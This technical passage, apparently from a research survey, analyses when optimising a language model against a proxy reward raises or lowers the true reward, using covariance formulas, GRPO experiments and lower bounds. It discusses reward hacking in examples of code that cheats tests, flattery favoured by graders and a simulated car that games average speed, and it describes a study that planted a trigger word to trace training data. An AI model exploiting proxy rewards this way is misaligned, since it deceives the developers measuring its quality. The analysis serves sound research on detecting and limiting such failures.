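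How accurate must a proxy be for a small tilt to help? Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, answer this for proxies that combine several cheap scores. Let μ be the best possible estimate of the true reward from those scores, meaning the average true reward of all outputs that share them. The covariance of μ with the true reward equals the variance of μ, so tilting by μ helps whenever the scores carry any information about the true reward on that prompt. For a fitted combination g, they derive a lower bound on the gain from a small tilt:

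gain ≥ η [ Var(μ) − √( Var(μ) × avoidable error ) ]

up to terms in η². The avoidable error is the mean squared difference between g and μ, so the bound is positive if this is smaller than the variance of μ. Nothing in the condition limits how much of the true reward the scores leave unexplained. But all the averages are over outputs of the current policy, and a proxy fitted to an earlier policy's outputs may no longer satisfy it.

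### Price's equation

The covariance formula has an exact version that holds for any change of policy, large or small. Let w(y) = π′(y | x)/π(y | x) be the factor by which the new policy π′ multiplies the probability of output y. If π′ never produces outputs that π could not, then on each prompt

ΔJ_true = Cov( w, R_true )

Sargood and colleagues prove this for tilts of any strength. Their one-line proof uses the facts that w averages to 1 under π and that the change in expected reward is the average of (w − 1) R_true.

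Evolutionary biologists have used the same identity for decades under the name of Price's equation, after George Price. In their version, a population contains several types, w is a type's fitness relative to the average, and z is some trait, such as body size. The change in the trait's average is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[ w Δz ]

The second term covers changes in the trait between parents and offspring. For a language model, the types are the possible answers and the trait is an answer's true reward. The update doesn't change the true reward of a given answer, so the second term is zero. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses the equation to relate natural selection to training algorithms, including gradient descent and Adam.

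Training a model on a proxy reward will also change the true reward if the two rewards covary across the model's answers, just as breeding animals only for size will also change their temperament if size and temperament covary in the population. The covariance of the rewards may change once training has changed which answers the model gives, as the covariance of the traits may after a few generations of breeding.

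Frank stresses that Price's equation is only a way of writing down a change and involves no assumptions about its cause. So it cannot be used to predict anything by itself. The prediction comes entirely from the assumption that w is close to 1 + η A_proxy.

### A training method for which the estimate is exact

One common training method satisfies that assumption exactly, even for large changes. In success conditioning, a developer collects outputs, keeps the successful ones, and trains the model to imitate them. Rejection sampling followed by supervised fine-tuning is the usual form for language models. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the ideal case in which the model learns to imitate them perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the new policy is then

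π₊(a | s) = π(a | s) ( 1 + A(s, a) / V(s) )

where s is the state (the prompt, or everything written so far), a is the action, and V(s) is the policy's chance of success from that state. This is the assumed reweighting with η = 1/V(s).

If the developer selects by a proxy measure of success, the proxy's advantage and value replace A and V, and Russo's proof of his Proposition 7.1 gives the consequence for the true reward. In each state, the new policy's average true advantage is

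Cov( A_true, A_proxy ) / V_proxy

with actions drawn from the old policy. To apply this to the three-answer example, suppose that the developer keeps each answer with a probability equal to its proxy reward. The formula gives 0.00972/0.532 = 0.0183. Direct calculation agrees: the plain, good and exploit answers end up with probabilities 0.846, 0.135 and 0.019, and the average true reward rises from 0.540 to 0.558.

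The proposition itself compares this gain with what selection by the true reward would achieve:

gain from proxy / gain from true reward = (CV_proxy / CV_true) × Corr( A_true, A_proxy )

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the action values divided by their mean. In the example, both factors happen to be about 0.65, so selecting by the proxy achieves 42% of the gain from selecting by the true reward. If a proxy separates the actions sharply enough, the first factor can be large enough to make the product exceed 1. A single round of selection by the proxy then raises the true reward more than a round of selection by the true reward does.

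Russo gives an example with 100 possible actions. Ninety-nine of them have an average true reward of 0.5, but their reward is usually close to 0 or close to 1. The last reliably gives about 0.9. The policy starts by choosing all 100 equally often, and an action succeeds under the proxy if its true reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose for simplicity that the 99 erratic actions share one distribution, in the middle of Russo's range. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable action succeeds 92% of the time and the others 30%, and one round of selection raises the average true reward by 0.0082. Selecting in proportion to the true reward itself raises it by only 0.0031. With a threshold of 0.99, the erratic actions succeed 6% of the time and the reliable one 1.5%, so the covariance is negative and the average true reward falls by 0.0030.

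### What the per-state formula leaves out

The proposition describes one state at a time, but an update also changes which states come up later. Russo separates the two effects with a standard result, the performance difference lemma:

ΔJ_true = Σ_s d(s) Ā(s) + Σ_s ( d′(s) − d(s) ) Ā(s)

Ā(s) is the new policy's average true advantage over the old policy in state s, and d(s) and d′(s) are how often the old and new policies visit that state. The first sum needs only data from the old policy. The second sum depends on which states the new policy visits, and a prediction from per-state covariances omits this sum.

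Suppose that a model answers programming questions by first choosing between an explanation in words and a piece of code.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Honest code | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Code that cheats the tests | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

Selecting by the proxy raises the share of answers in code from 10% to 38%. Under the old policy, code has a slightly higher average true reward than words, so this shift contributes +0.0112. Selection also raises the share of code answers that cheat from 10% to 18%, which lowers the average true reward of code by 0.0491. The first sum weights this loss by the old policy's 10% share of code, so it predicts an overall gain of 0.0063. The new policy writes code nearly four times as often, and the second sum, −0.0137, accounts for the loss on the additional code. The true reward therefore falls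 by 0.0074.

The covariance over whole answers gives −0.0074 directly. When a language model writes its answer without interruption, we can avoid the problem by treating the answer as a single action, because the only randomness between tokens comes from the model's own choices. In a game or a robotics task, the environment is random too. A policy can imitate the actions in a successful episode but not the luck, so the covariance over whole episodes isn't exact either.

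Russo proves that success conditioning with the true reward never lowers performance, even when the update changes which states the policy visits later. That guarantee depends on Ā(s) being zero or positive in every state. With a proxy, Ā(s) can be positive in some states and negative in others, and if the updated policy visits the negative states more often, the losses there can outweigh the gains elsewhere.

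### Correlation instead of covariance

Covariances are hard to compare between proxies because they depend on the scale of the scores. Changing a grader's scale from 0–1 to 0–100 multiplies its covariance with the true reward by 100 without making it a better grader. Ye and Benton therefore measure agreement with the advantage correlation, which divides each prompt's covariance by the two standard deviations and then averages over prompts:

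ρ = E_x[ Cov( A_true, A_proxy | x ) / ( σ_true(x) σ_proxy(x) ) ]

In the three-answer example, this is 0.0097/(0.153 × 0.098) = 0.65. They also consider the raw-reward correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two scores over all outputs to all prompts together. They resample both prompts and outputs to estimate that measuring correlation cleanly takes on the order of a thousand labelled samples.

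Dividing by the proxy's standard deviation loses little, because GRPO does the same before it computes an update. Dividing by the true reward's standard deviation removes the size of the effect. If every answer to a prompt is about equally good, the correlation can be perfect and training on that prompt will still achieve almost nothing. For updates that divide by the proxy's standard deviation, the covariance estimate becomes

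ΔJ_true ≈ η E_x[ ρ(x) σ_true(x) ]

where ρ(x) is the correlation on prompt x. Averaging ρ(x) alone can even give the wrong sign. Suppose that the correlation is +0.9 on one prompt, where the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.02, and −0.3 on another, where the standard deviation is 0.20. The advantage correlation is +0.3. But the first prompt contributes 0.9 × 0.02 = +0.018 and the second −0.3 × 0.20 = −0.060, so the predicted change in true reward is negative.

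The correlation also varies with the policy and the prompt, even when the proxy is fixed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a right-or-wrong checker that accepts a fraction δ_FP of wrong answers and rejects a fraction δ_FN of correct ones. The gap between the average GRPO advantages of correct and wrong answers is J/σ_proxy, where J = 1 − δ_FP − δ_FN is Youden's index. If p is the policy's chance of answering correctly, the covariance of the two rewards is J p(1 − p). Its sign depends only on J, so training helps if the two error rates sum to less than 1 and does harm if they sum to more. The size of the correlation also depends on p. For a checker with both error rates at 10%, the correlation is 0.80 on prompts that the model solves half the time and 0.50 on prompts that it solves 5% of the time.

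This simple rule assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. An exploit breaks this assumption because it is a kind of wrong answer that the checker nearly always accepts, and training can make it more common.

Small samples per prompt distort the correlation further. In the three-answer example with groups of eight, 43% of groups contain only plain answers, so their correlation is undefined. Of the remaining groups, 86% contain plain and good answers but no exploit, and their correlation is exactly 1. The average over all groups with a defined correlation is therefore 0.78 instead of 0.65. The covariance has no such bias when computed with a divisor of seven. Group-based advantages are also systematically too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers.

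### Pooling different prompts

A more serious flaw is that the raw-reward correlation mixes differences between answers to the same prompt with differences between prompts. Suppose a model gives two equally likely answers to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy | B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard | C | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard | D | 0.2 | 0.3 |

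The correlation over all four answers is 0.95. But on each prompt the worse answer gets the higher proxy reward, so the correlation within each prompt is −1. Training on this proxy makes B and D more common and lowers the true reward.

The pooled covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(R_true, R_proxy) = E_x[ covariance within prompt x ] + covariance of the prompt averages

In the table, the pooled covariance is 0.0875, the sum of −0.0025 within prompts and +0.0900 between prompts. Training can move probability only among answers to the same prompt. It cannot replace a hard prompt with an easy one, so the between-prompt part does not affect what an update will do, even though it makes the pooled covariance positive here.

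The pooled correlation can also be too low. It may be close to zero even if a proxy ranks the answers to every prompt perfectly, because the proxy scores some topics much higher than others. Ye and Benton warn of this kind of bias when a reward model systematically gives higher scores to certain groups of prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards before calculating anything removes both errors.

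### How much rare answers count

In the three-answer example, the covariance and gradient estimates both predict that a small update will raise the true reward. The exploit's negative contribution is equal in size to 26% of the net covariance but only about 1% of the net inner product between the gradients.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a formula that explains the difference. They study a policy in which each output y has a feature vector φ(y), and its logit is the inner product of φ(y) with the parameters. Their Proposition 1 states how fast the logit of y changes when the parameters follow the gradient of the expected proxy reward:

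d/dt logit(y) = π(y) A_proxy(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ_{z ≠ y} π(z) A_proxy(z) φ(z) · φ(y)

The first term is the effect of y's own reward, and the sum is the effect of all the other outputs. If the feature vectors have length one and are perpendicular, the sum is zero and each logit changes at the rate π(y) A_proxy(y). This is the same as giving each output its own adjustable logit.

Under an exponential tilt, by contrast, the logit of y changes at the rate A_proxy(y), apart from a shared constant that has no effect. The gradient update multiplies this rate by π(y), so the gradient estimate weights outputs by their squared probability, while the covariance estimate weights them by their probability. The exploit's logit rises at a rate of 0.468 under the tilt and 0.0047 under the gradient update.

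The better weighting depends on the training method. The natural gradient rescales the ordinary gradient using the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each parameter. When each answer has its own logit, the natural gradient produces exactly the tilt, and plain gradient descent produces the squared weighting. A large network trained with Adam follows neither rule, mainly because its outputs share parameters.

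### Outputs that move together

Shared parameters violate the assumption that each output's probability changes independently. In Shang and colleagues' formula, an output with a below-average proxy reward can still have its logit pushed up if its features resemble those of high-scoring outputs. For a general network, the gradient ∇ log π(y) takes the place of the feature vector. Ignoring the effects of the optimiser, one can then write the gradient estimate for a prompt as an average over pairs of outputs:

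ΔJ_true ≈ α E_{y, z}[ A_true(y) A_proxy(z) k(y, z) ], with k(y, z) = ∇ log π(y) · ∇ log π(z)

where α is the step size. The covariance estimate is the special case in which k(y, z) is zero for two different outputs and 1/π(y) when an output is paired with itself. A real network has neither property, so the two estimates can disagree about the sign.

A small change to the three-answer example is enough to produce a disagreement. Suppose that the plain and good answers are worded much alike and the exploit looks like neither. All three feature vectors have length one, the exploit's is perpendicular to the other two, and the plain and good answers have a cosine similarity of s. The rewards and probabilities are the same as before, so the covariance is still +0.0097. The predicted change for a gradient step of size 1 is now

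ΔJ_true ≈ 0.00201 − 0.00206 s

and it turns negative once s exceeds about 0.976. Training pushes the plain answer down and the good answer up, but they share most of their features, so the two pushes nearly cancel. The exploit has its features to itself and receives its small push in full. At s = 0.99, a step of size 100 raises the exploit's probability from 0.010 to 0.026 and the good answer's only from 0.090 to 0.093. The proxy reward rises by 0.009 and the true reward falls by 0.006.

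The similarity has to be high in this case, but sharing across prompts can reverse the sign more easily. Shang and colleagues analyse only one prompt at a time, though the same reasoning extends to many. An exploit such as flattering the reader may look much the same on every prompt, whereas a good answer to one question has little in common with a good answer to another. Suppose that N prompts each have the three answers of the original example. The plain and good answers have separate parameters on each prompt, but a single parameter controls the exploit on all of them. The pushes on that parameter add up, so it moves N times as far as it would for one prompt. If the other parameters move as they did in the single-prompt example, the predicted change per prompt is

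ΔJ_true ≈ 0.002035 − 0.0000253 N

which is negative for more than 80 prompts. The covariance is +0.0097 on every prompt, however many there are.

Similarity between outputs can also help a policy reach the best one. Shang and colleagues show that probability can build up on a mediocre output and delay the policy from reaching the best output for a long time. If the two outputs' features have a negative inner product, the delay gets worse and the policy may never reach the best output. If the inner product is positive, pushing up the mediocre output also pushes up the best one, and the delay need not occur. These results cover policies with fixed features and exact gradients, whereas a language model's features change during training.

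One can check the independence assumption without true labels by running a trial update on a copy of the model. If the assumption holds, the log-probability of each freshly sampled output changes in proportion to its proxy advantage, apart from a constant for each prompt. In the three-answer example, the assumption implies that a small update raises the exploit's log-probability 1.7 times as much as the good answer's. In the version with s = 0.99, it rises about 25 times as much.

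## Tests of the first-order estimates on language models

Ye and Benton derived both first-order estimates and ran them alongside real training. They compared the gradient estimate's predictions with the change in true reward that followed, and tracked the advantage correlation as the policy changed.

### The two tasks

Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words. The expert for stories, Claude Opus 4.1, critiqued each one and then scored it from 0 to 100, and this score was the true reward. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans, each describing the best first experiment for a given research proposal. The expert for plans, Claude Opus 4.5, graded them on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher. The proxy rewards were grades from the smaller models, Qwen3-8B for stories and Haiku 4.5 for plans.

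The training method for the stories closely resembled GRPO, with 64 stories per update, the Adam optimiser and no KL penalty. Every update used fresh stories from the current policy, so clipping should have had almost no effect. Training directly on the expert's score produced gains of 39 points on the stories and 18 on the plans, and Ye and Benton judged each proxy by how much of these gains it could reproduce.

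Long training on a fixed proxy tends to cause over-optimisation, so training proceeded in rounds. In each round, the policy trained on the proxy for several hundred updates, the expert graded new outputs, and the results were used to improve the proxy. The most successful proxies learned to reproduce the expert's full written critique as well as its score. With 20,000 graded stories at the start and 10,000 more after every 800 updates, training on such a proxy achieved the same gain as direct training. With 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 updates, it achieved about 80% of that gain. The runs therefore included long stretches in which the proxy worked and others in which it failed, and a useful predictor should distinguish the two.

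### Predicted and actual changes

For a story-writing run, Ye and Benton added up the gradient estimate's predictions step by step and compared the running total with the expert's actual scores. The total was too high. Nearly all the predictions were positive, even while the expert's score was falling. At step 560 the estimate predicted a fall, but a much smaller one than occurred.

The estimate got the sign wrong over whole stretches of training, although the sign is supposed to be easier to predict than the size of the change. Predicting a gain every time, without using the gradients, would have produced nearly the same forecasts. This is the most direct test of the gradient estimate on a language model, but it consists of one figure for one of the two tasks.

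Ye and Benton suggest that the true reward can fall much more abruptly than it rises. Stories sometimes became incoherent, contained hallucinations or ran far too long, and any of these problems could make the score collapse. They offer this as one possible reason, which they did not test.

First-order estimates can miss a collapse only if it happens within a few updates, because the estimate is recomputed from the current policy at each update. Suppose the share of incoherent stories rises from 1% to 50%, and each update adds the same amount to the log-odds of incoherence. If the rise takes fifty updates, exact first-order predictions add up to 48 of the 49 percentage points. If it takes ten, they add up to 43, and if it takes one, the prediction is less than 5. The fall at step 560 fits this explanation. A long decline during which the predictions stay positive fits it less well. Other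 causes are possible, and neither they nor this explanation have been tested.

The most likely explanation, given the bias described earlier, is that both gradients were estimated from the same outputs. Ye and Benton say they obtained the true gradient by replacing the proxy's rewards with the expert's in the policy gradient, which suggests that they used the same 64 stories for both. A batch of 64 gives 64 pairs of a story with itself and 4,032 pairs of different stories. The self-pairs therefore dominate if their terms are on average more than 63 times as large as the others, which is plausible for long texts on different topics. The estimate would then stay positive as long as the two graders broadly agreed.

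Noise in the updates could also make the total too high. An update based on 64 stories moves the parameters partly at random. To first order, the random part has no effect on average, because it is as likely to raise the true reward as to lower it. But a random change to the parameters of a model that already writes well probably does more harm than good, because there are more ways to spoil a story than to improve it. That harm appears only in the second-order terms, which the predictions leave out. Because it has the same sign at every step, it can build up over hundreds of updates.

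The swapped gradient may also differ from the gradient of the expected true reward. In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation preserves the expected direction of each prompt's gradient when rewards are binary. They also give a counterexample for non-binary rewards, and Ye and Benton's scores ran from 0 to 100. If Ye and Benton kept this division when they swapped the rewards, their estimate used the gradient of a slightly different objective. This alone seems unlikely to turn a long decline into a predicted rise.

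Grading a separate batch of stories to estimate the true gradient would remove the self-pairs but not the other causes. If the predictions then turned negative during the declines, the gradient estimate would be more reliable than the published figure suggests.

### What the advantage correlation predicted

With the default grading prompts, the proxy's scores correlated positively with the expert's. By the covariance argument, training on the proxy's scores should therefore raise the true reward, but it did so only some of the time. In later rounds of one story experiment, the expert's score fell even though the advantage correlation was at times still positive. A positive correlation therefore does not reliably predict whether the true reward will rise or fall.

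The correlation was more useful for choosing between proxies of the same kind, such as two rubrics written by the same procedure or two sets of worked examples in the grader's prompt. Ye and Benton found that, among such proxies, the one with the higher correlation was the better choice. The correlation also identified a bad proxy before any reinforcement learning. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a small number of the expert's gradings, it agreed with the expert less than it had without fine-tuning, and reversing this took between 1,000 and 10,000 gradings.

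The correlation at the start of a round could be misleading when comparing proxies built in different ways. Ye and Benton trained one version of the proxy to output only a number, using as many graded stories as the most successful version but without the expert's written comments. Each time they updated this scalar proxy, its correlation on the current policy's stories rose sharply. But over-optimisation set in within 200 training steps in every round, and both the correlation and the expert's score dropped steeply within a few hundred steps. The proxy trained on full critiques kept its correlation for much longer. The correlation generally fell during training, and faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise.

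A further experiment shows that the starting correlation can predict little about a whole run. Ye and Benton took the proxies from three successive rounds and used each to train a new copy of the original Qwen3-8B. All three agreed with the expert about equally well near the start, but after several hundred updates the proxies from later rounds agreed better. Training on the second- or third-round proxy reproduced the full gain from direct training, while training on the first-round proxy did not. The first-round proxy had been trained only on stories by the original model, whereas the later ones had also been trained on stories by models already trained on a proxy.

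The three-answer example shows how this can happen. The original proxy gives the exploit the top score, and the repaired one gives it 0. If the policy produces the exploit once in 10,000 answers and the good answer just under 10% of the time, the two proxies have almost the same correlation with the true reward, 0.996 and 1.000. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no exploit. At the example's usual probabilities, with the exploit at 1%, the correlations are 0.65 and 0.98. The gap is larger because the policy more often produces the exploit, which is the answer on which the proxies differ.

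A developer could measure the correlation repeatedly during training, but each clean measurement takes about 1,000 expert grades. In the fine-tuning set-up that needed the fewest grades, the expert graded a total of 1,500 new stories per round. A developer can use these grades for both measurement and fine-tuning by measuring the old proxy's correlation on them before fine-tuning. This gives one measurement every 500 updates, which is too infrequent to catch the scalar proxy's failure within 200 updates.

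On the planning task, over-optimisation came more suddenly, and further rounds of rubric writing, examples or fine-tuning often did little to raise the correlation. The fine-tuned proxies still reproduced the whole 18-point gain on this task.

These findings come from two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and runs with the same data but different random seeds gave noticeably different results. A model stood in for the expert, and a smaller model served as the proxy. The two may make similar mistakes, in which case they would agree more, and perhaps for longer, than a proxy and a person would.

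Experiments on mathematics problems don't need a stand-in expert, because each answer is either right or wrong. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models with a proxy that treats the model's most common answer to a problem as the correct one. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the most common answer was right less and less often, so the proxy tracked the true reward less and less closely, as Ye and Benton's did.

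Wang and colleagues then corrected the proxy on a limited number of problems. They compared several ways of choosing which ones, including at random and by how the model's answers were distributed. Runs that used these methods still collapsed. The largest gains came from correcting the problems with the biggest gap between true and proxy advantages:

gap = ‖A_true − A_proxy‖

where each A lists the advantages of the G answers in a group, divided by their standard deviation. If both rewards vary within the group, the gap equals √(2G(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation of the two rewards in that group. So choosing the largest gaps amounts to choosing the prompts with the lowest correlation. This is good evidence that disagreement between the advantages marks the places where a proxy does harm. But calculating the gap requires the true label for every problem, and knowing which prompts are worst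 does not settle whether training on all of them together will raise the true reward.

### Choosing training data by first-order scores

Gradient products have worked better for choosing training data than for predicting the effects of training. Yang and colleagues used them to choose mathematics and reasoning problems for language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they calculated the policy gradient on up to 200 problems with trusted answers, compared it with the gradient from each of 5,120 candidate problems, and trained on the quarter with the highest cosine similarity. They report that this beat other selection methods in three difficult settings, one with unreliable rewards. It added about 65% to the computation needed for training.

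Choosing data is easier than forecasting, because a score only has to be right somewhat more often than chance. If the predicted and actual usefulness of problems follow a bell curve and have a correlation of just 0.2, the best-scoring quarter is about 0.25 standard deviations more useful than average, which adds up over a long training run. But the score explains only 4% of the variation in usefulness, so it is nearly worthless as a forecast for any single problem.

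Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured correlations of about that size in *RL-IF*, using two simulated walking robots. They removed subsets of the training data, trained again over two consecutive rounds, and measured the effect on a stand-in for expected reward. They then compared this effect with the sum of the removed records' first-order scores. When the scores were plain gradient products, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.06 on one robot, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.14 on the other. When the scores also accounted for how each record's effect carries through later gradient steps, the correlations rose to 0.19 and 0.22.

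This test is closer to predicting a change in reward than data selection is, because it compares a sum of first-order terms with a measured outcome. The results are poor, perhaps partly because each retraining collected new random experience, so even a perfect prediction would not have correlated perfectly with the outcome. The robots' policies are also much smaller than a language model, and the removed records account for only part of each update.

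Even scores this weak were good enough for filtering. When Liu and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment on GPT-Neo 2.7B, training with their improved scores reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training. It was also more than twice as fast as the filter of Hu and colleagues, which uses plain gradient products within a single round.

### Tracing a planted behaviour

None of these filtering results shows that the scores picked out the right outputs for the right reason. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) built a test with a known answer by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples first taught the model the association. Then, in the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, a random half of the model's outputs qualified for a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. Each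 method had to find the outputs that had earned the bonus.

These outputs did strengthen the behaviour. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, Nautiyal retrained the model without them, and the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT dropped by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other outputs made no difference.

Nautiyal's test kit, BehaviorTrace, first scored whole training steps by the product of the step's gradient and the gradient that makes QZXBT more likely. It then selected as many outputs as had earned the bonus, starting with those from the highest-scoring steps. About 40% of the selected outputs had earned the bonus, compared with 9% for random selection. Ranking the steps by gradient size alone, ignoring QZXBT, was also right about 40% of the time, and on two of the three random seeds it matched or beat the best targeted method.

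GRPO's advantage calculation explains why. Only groups with differing rewards contribute to the gradient, and the bonus made rewards differ, so steps with large gradients tended to be steps where the bonus applied. The scores identified the steps in which the model learned something, not the outputs from which it learned QZXBT. Among the early steps with nonzero gradients, no method beat chance by more than about 3 percentage points. Because each step had a single gradient, even perfect knowledge of the steps would have added only about 11 points.

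BehaviorTrace then calculated a separate gradient for each output, using new outputs from the model at step 100. By then, between 82% and 93% of the model's responses contained QZXBT and a response without it was unusual, so ranking responses by how probable the model found them identified the behaviour at least as well as the gradient scores did. Nautiyal corrected for this. The table gives the chance that, after this correction, each method ranked an output with QZXBT above one without it from the same group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

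| Ranking by | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The three runs had identical settings, but each would have supported a different conclusion. Even with the same seed 1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when Nautiyal drew new outputs, a drop that could be due to chance.

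Nautiyal's results do not rule out using gradient products to predict changes in reward. Tracing a behaviour to individual outputs requires each output's term to be roughly right, but predicting the effect of an update requires only their sum to be, and errors in the terms may partly cancel. Gradient size did well at finding the planted steps, but it has no sign, so a developer could not use it to predict whether the next update will raise or lower the true reward. The study also tested only one small model and one artificial behaviour, and did not compare predicted rewards with actual ones.

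The same controls apply to forecasts of true reward. A forecast should beat a simple rule that uses no true labels, such as always predicting a gain, and nothing in Ye and Benton's figure indicates that theirs would. A forecaster should also repeat the calculation on a new sample of outputs before trusting it, because the result may not replicate.

The choice of responses used to calculate the target gradient also matters. Nautiyal calculated the gradient that makes QZXBT more likely both from responses in which the model had used the word and from artificial responses that began with it. The gradient of the word itself had a cosine of between 0.11 and 0.30 with the version from real responses. Its cosine with the artificial version was close to zero on two seeds and −0.11 on the third, so the artificial target could point the wrong way. For predicting reward, this favours having an expert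 grade the policy's own outputs over calculating the true gradient from example answers that an expert has written.

The word's gradient was clear when Nautiyal looked at the word alone, but the other tokens obscured it over a whole response. An exploit that takes up one sentence of a long answer, such as a line of flattery, may be just as hard to detect in the answer's total gradient.

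## Lower bounds for larger changes of policy

First-order estimates can be wrong by any amount once the policy has moved far enough. A lower bound on the change in true reward gives less information but holds however far the policy moves. It limits how far the true reward can have fallen, given how much the policy has changed and how closely the proxy matches the true reward. If the bound is above zero, the true reward must have risen. The main difficulty is finding a description of the proxy's errors that a developer can measure and that still leaves the bound above zero.

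### A bound from the largest error

Suppose that the proxy and the true reward differ by at most ε at every step, whatever the model does. Over an episode of H steps the two totals then differ by at most Hε. This holds for the old policy and for the new one, so

ΔJ_true ≥ ΔJ_proxy − 2Hε

H is 1 when a whole answer counts as one action. In the three-answer example ε is also 1, because the exploit has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The proxy can rise by at most 0.468, so at its tightest the bound limits the fall in true reward to 1.532. The true reward starts at 0.54 and cannot go below zero, so the bound gives no information.

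Repairing the proxy so that the exploit scores 0 reduces ε to 0.2, the error on the good answer. The repaired proxy can rise by at most 0.278, which is still less than 2ε, so the bound does not guarantee any gain, even for a policy that always gives the good answer and raises the true reward by 0.46. An error that is the same for every answer cancels out, so one can replace 2ε with the gap between the largest and smallest errors. This gap is 0.2, and the bound then guarantees that the same policy raises the true reward by at least 0.078.

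Many proxies have no useful ε. One task in *Correlated Proxies* is a traffic simulation in which a few computer-controlled cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the average commute time, and the proxy is the average speed. If a controlled car stops permanently on the on-ramp, highway traffic flows faster and the average speed rises, but the delay for the cars stuck behind it grows without limit.

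### The trust-region bound

In a task with many steps, the second sum in the performance difference lemma, which covers the change in the states visited, is unknown until someone runs the new policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, limited the size of that sum. Let L be the old policy's return plus the gain predicted from the states that the old policy visits. Then

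J_true(new) ≥ L − 4 A_max γ α² / (1 − γ)²

A_max is the largest true advantage in absolute value, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. α is the largest change in action probabilities in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes. α is squared because the omitted effect requires the new policy both to reach different states and to act differently in them.

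With γ = 0.99, the correction is 39,600 A_max α². The predicted gain is at most 200 A_max α, so the bound can be positive only if α is below about 0.5%. Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty their theory recommended would make the steps very small, so they limited the average KL divergence instead.

In the earlier example, where a model chooses between words and code, there are two steps and no discounting, so the correction is 4 A_max α². The share of code rises from 10% to 38% and the largest advantage is 0.54, which makes the correction 0.17. The effect that the prediction left out was 0.014. Because the predicted gain is 0.006 and the correction is 0.17, the bound does not show whether the true reward rises or falls.

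The bound also doesn't account for errors in the proxy, because L uses true advantages. When a language model's whole answer counts as one action, the prompts don't depend on the policy, so there is no omitted sum to limit.

### A bound from the correlation

A bound that covers both problems needs a way to describe everything that a policy does. An occupancy measure gives the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

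μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s and a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. The policy's average reward per step is then the sum of μ(s, a) R(s, a), which is linear in μ however complicated the environment is. If a language model gives one answer per prompt, μ is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer.

*Correlated Proxies* measures each reward in standard deviations over the behaviour of a base policy, the one from which training starts. If r is the correlation of the two rewards over that behaviour, and r is positive, then for any new policy

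ΔJ_true / σ_true ≥ (1/r) [ ΔJ_proxy / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new occupancy measure from the old one. It is the average of (w − 1)² under the base policy, where w is the factor by which the new policy multiplies the frequency of a state and action. The proof has three steps. Write Z for a reward after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

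1. Split the proxy into a part along the true reward and a remainder: Z_proxy = r Z_true + U. Under the base policy U has mean zero and variance 1 − r², and it is uncorrelated with Z_true.
2. Average both sides under the new policy: ΔJ_proxy / σ_proxy = r ΔJ_true / σ_true + E_new[U].
3. E_new[U] equals the base policy's average of (w − 1)U, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most √(χ² (1 − r²)). Putting this into the second line and dividing by r gives the bound.

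The bound holds for any training method, as long as the new policy produces only outputs that the base policy can also produce. It doesn't require a limit on the proxy's error on any single output, and the proxy can be badly wrong about a rare one, because making a rare output common raises χ² steeply.

Only r and σ_true require true labels, and the labelled outputs come from the base policy. For a fitted reward model, the mean squared error also gives a lower bound on r. If the error on the base policy's outputs is a fraction e of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − e.

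In the three-answer example r is 0.65. The table applies the bound to exponential tilts of increasing strength η.

| η | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.013 | +0.0064 | +0.0106 |
| 5 | 0.096 | 1.06 | +0.045 | +0.059 |
| 10 | 0.274 | 13.7 | −0.0014 | −0.0014 |
| 20 | 0.438 | 72.4 | −0.47 | −0.40 |

At η = 10 the covariance estimate predicts a gain of 0.097, while the bound correctly does not guarantee one. The bound nearly matches the actual change there because there are only three answers. Their probabilities must add up to one, so an update can change them in only two independent ways, one along the true reward and one along U. Slightly below η = 10 the true reward is back where it started, so the whole change lies along U. This is the worst case in the third step of the proof, so the bound is exact at that point.

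With more answers, part of an update can lie along neither direction. That part adds to χ² without changing either reward, so the bound gets looser.

The same quantities also support a tighter bound. Let d be the proxy's gain in standard deviations. Splitting the true reward along the proxy, instead of the proxy along the true reward, gives

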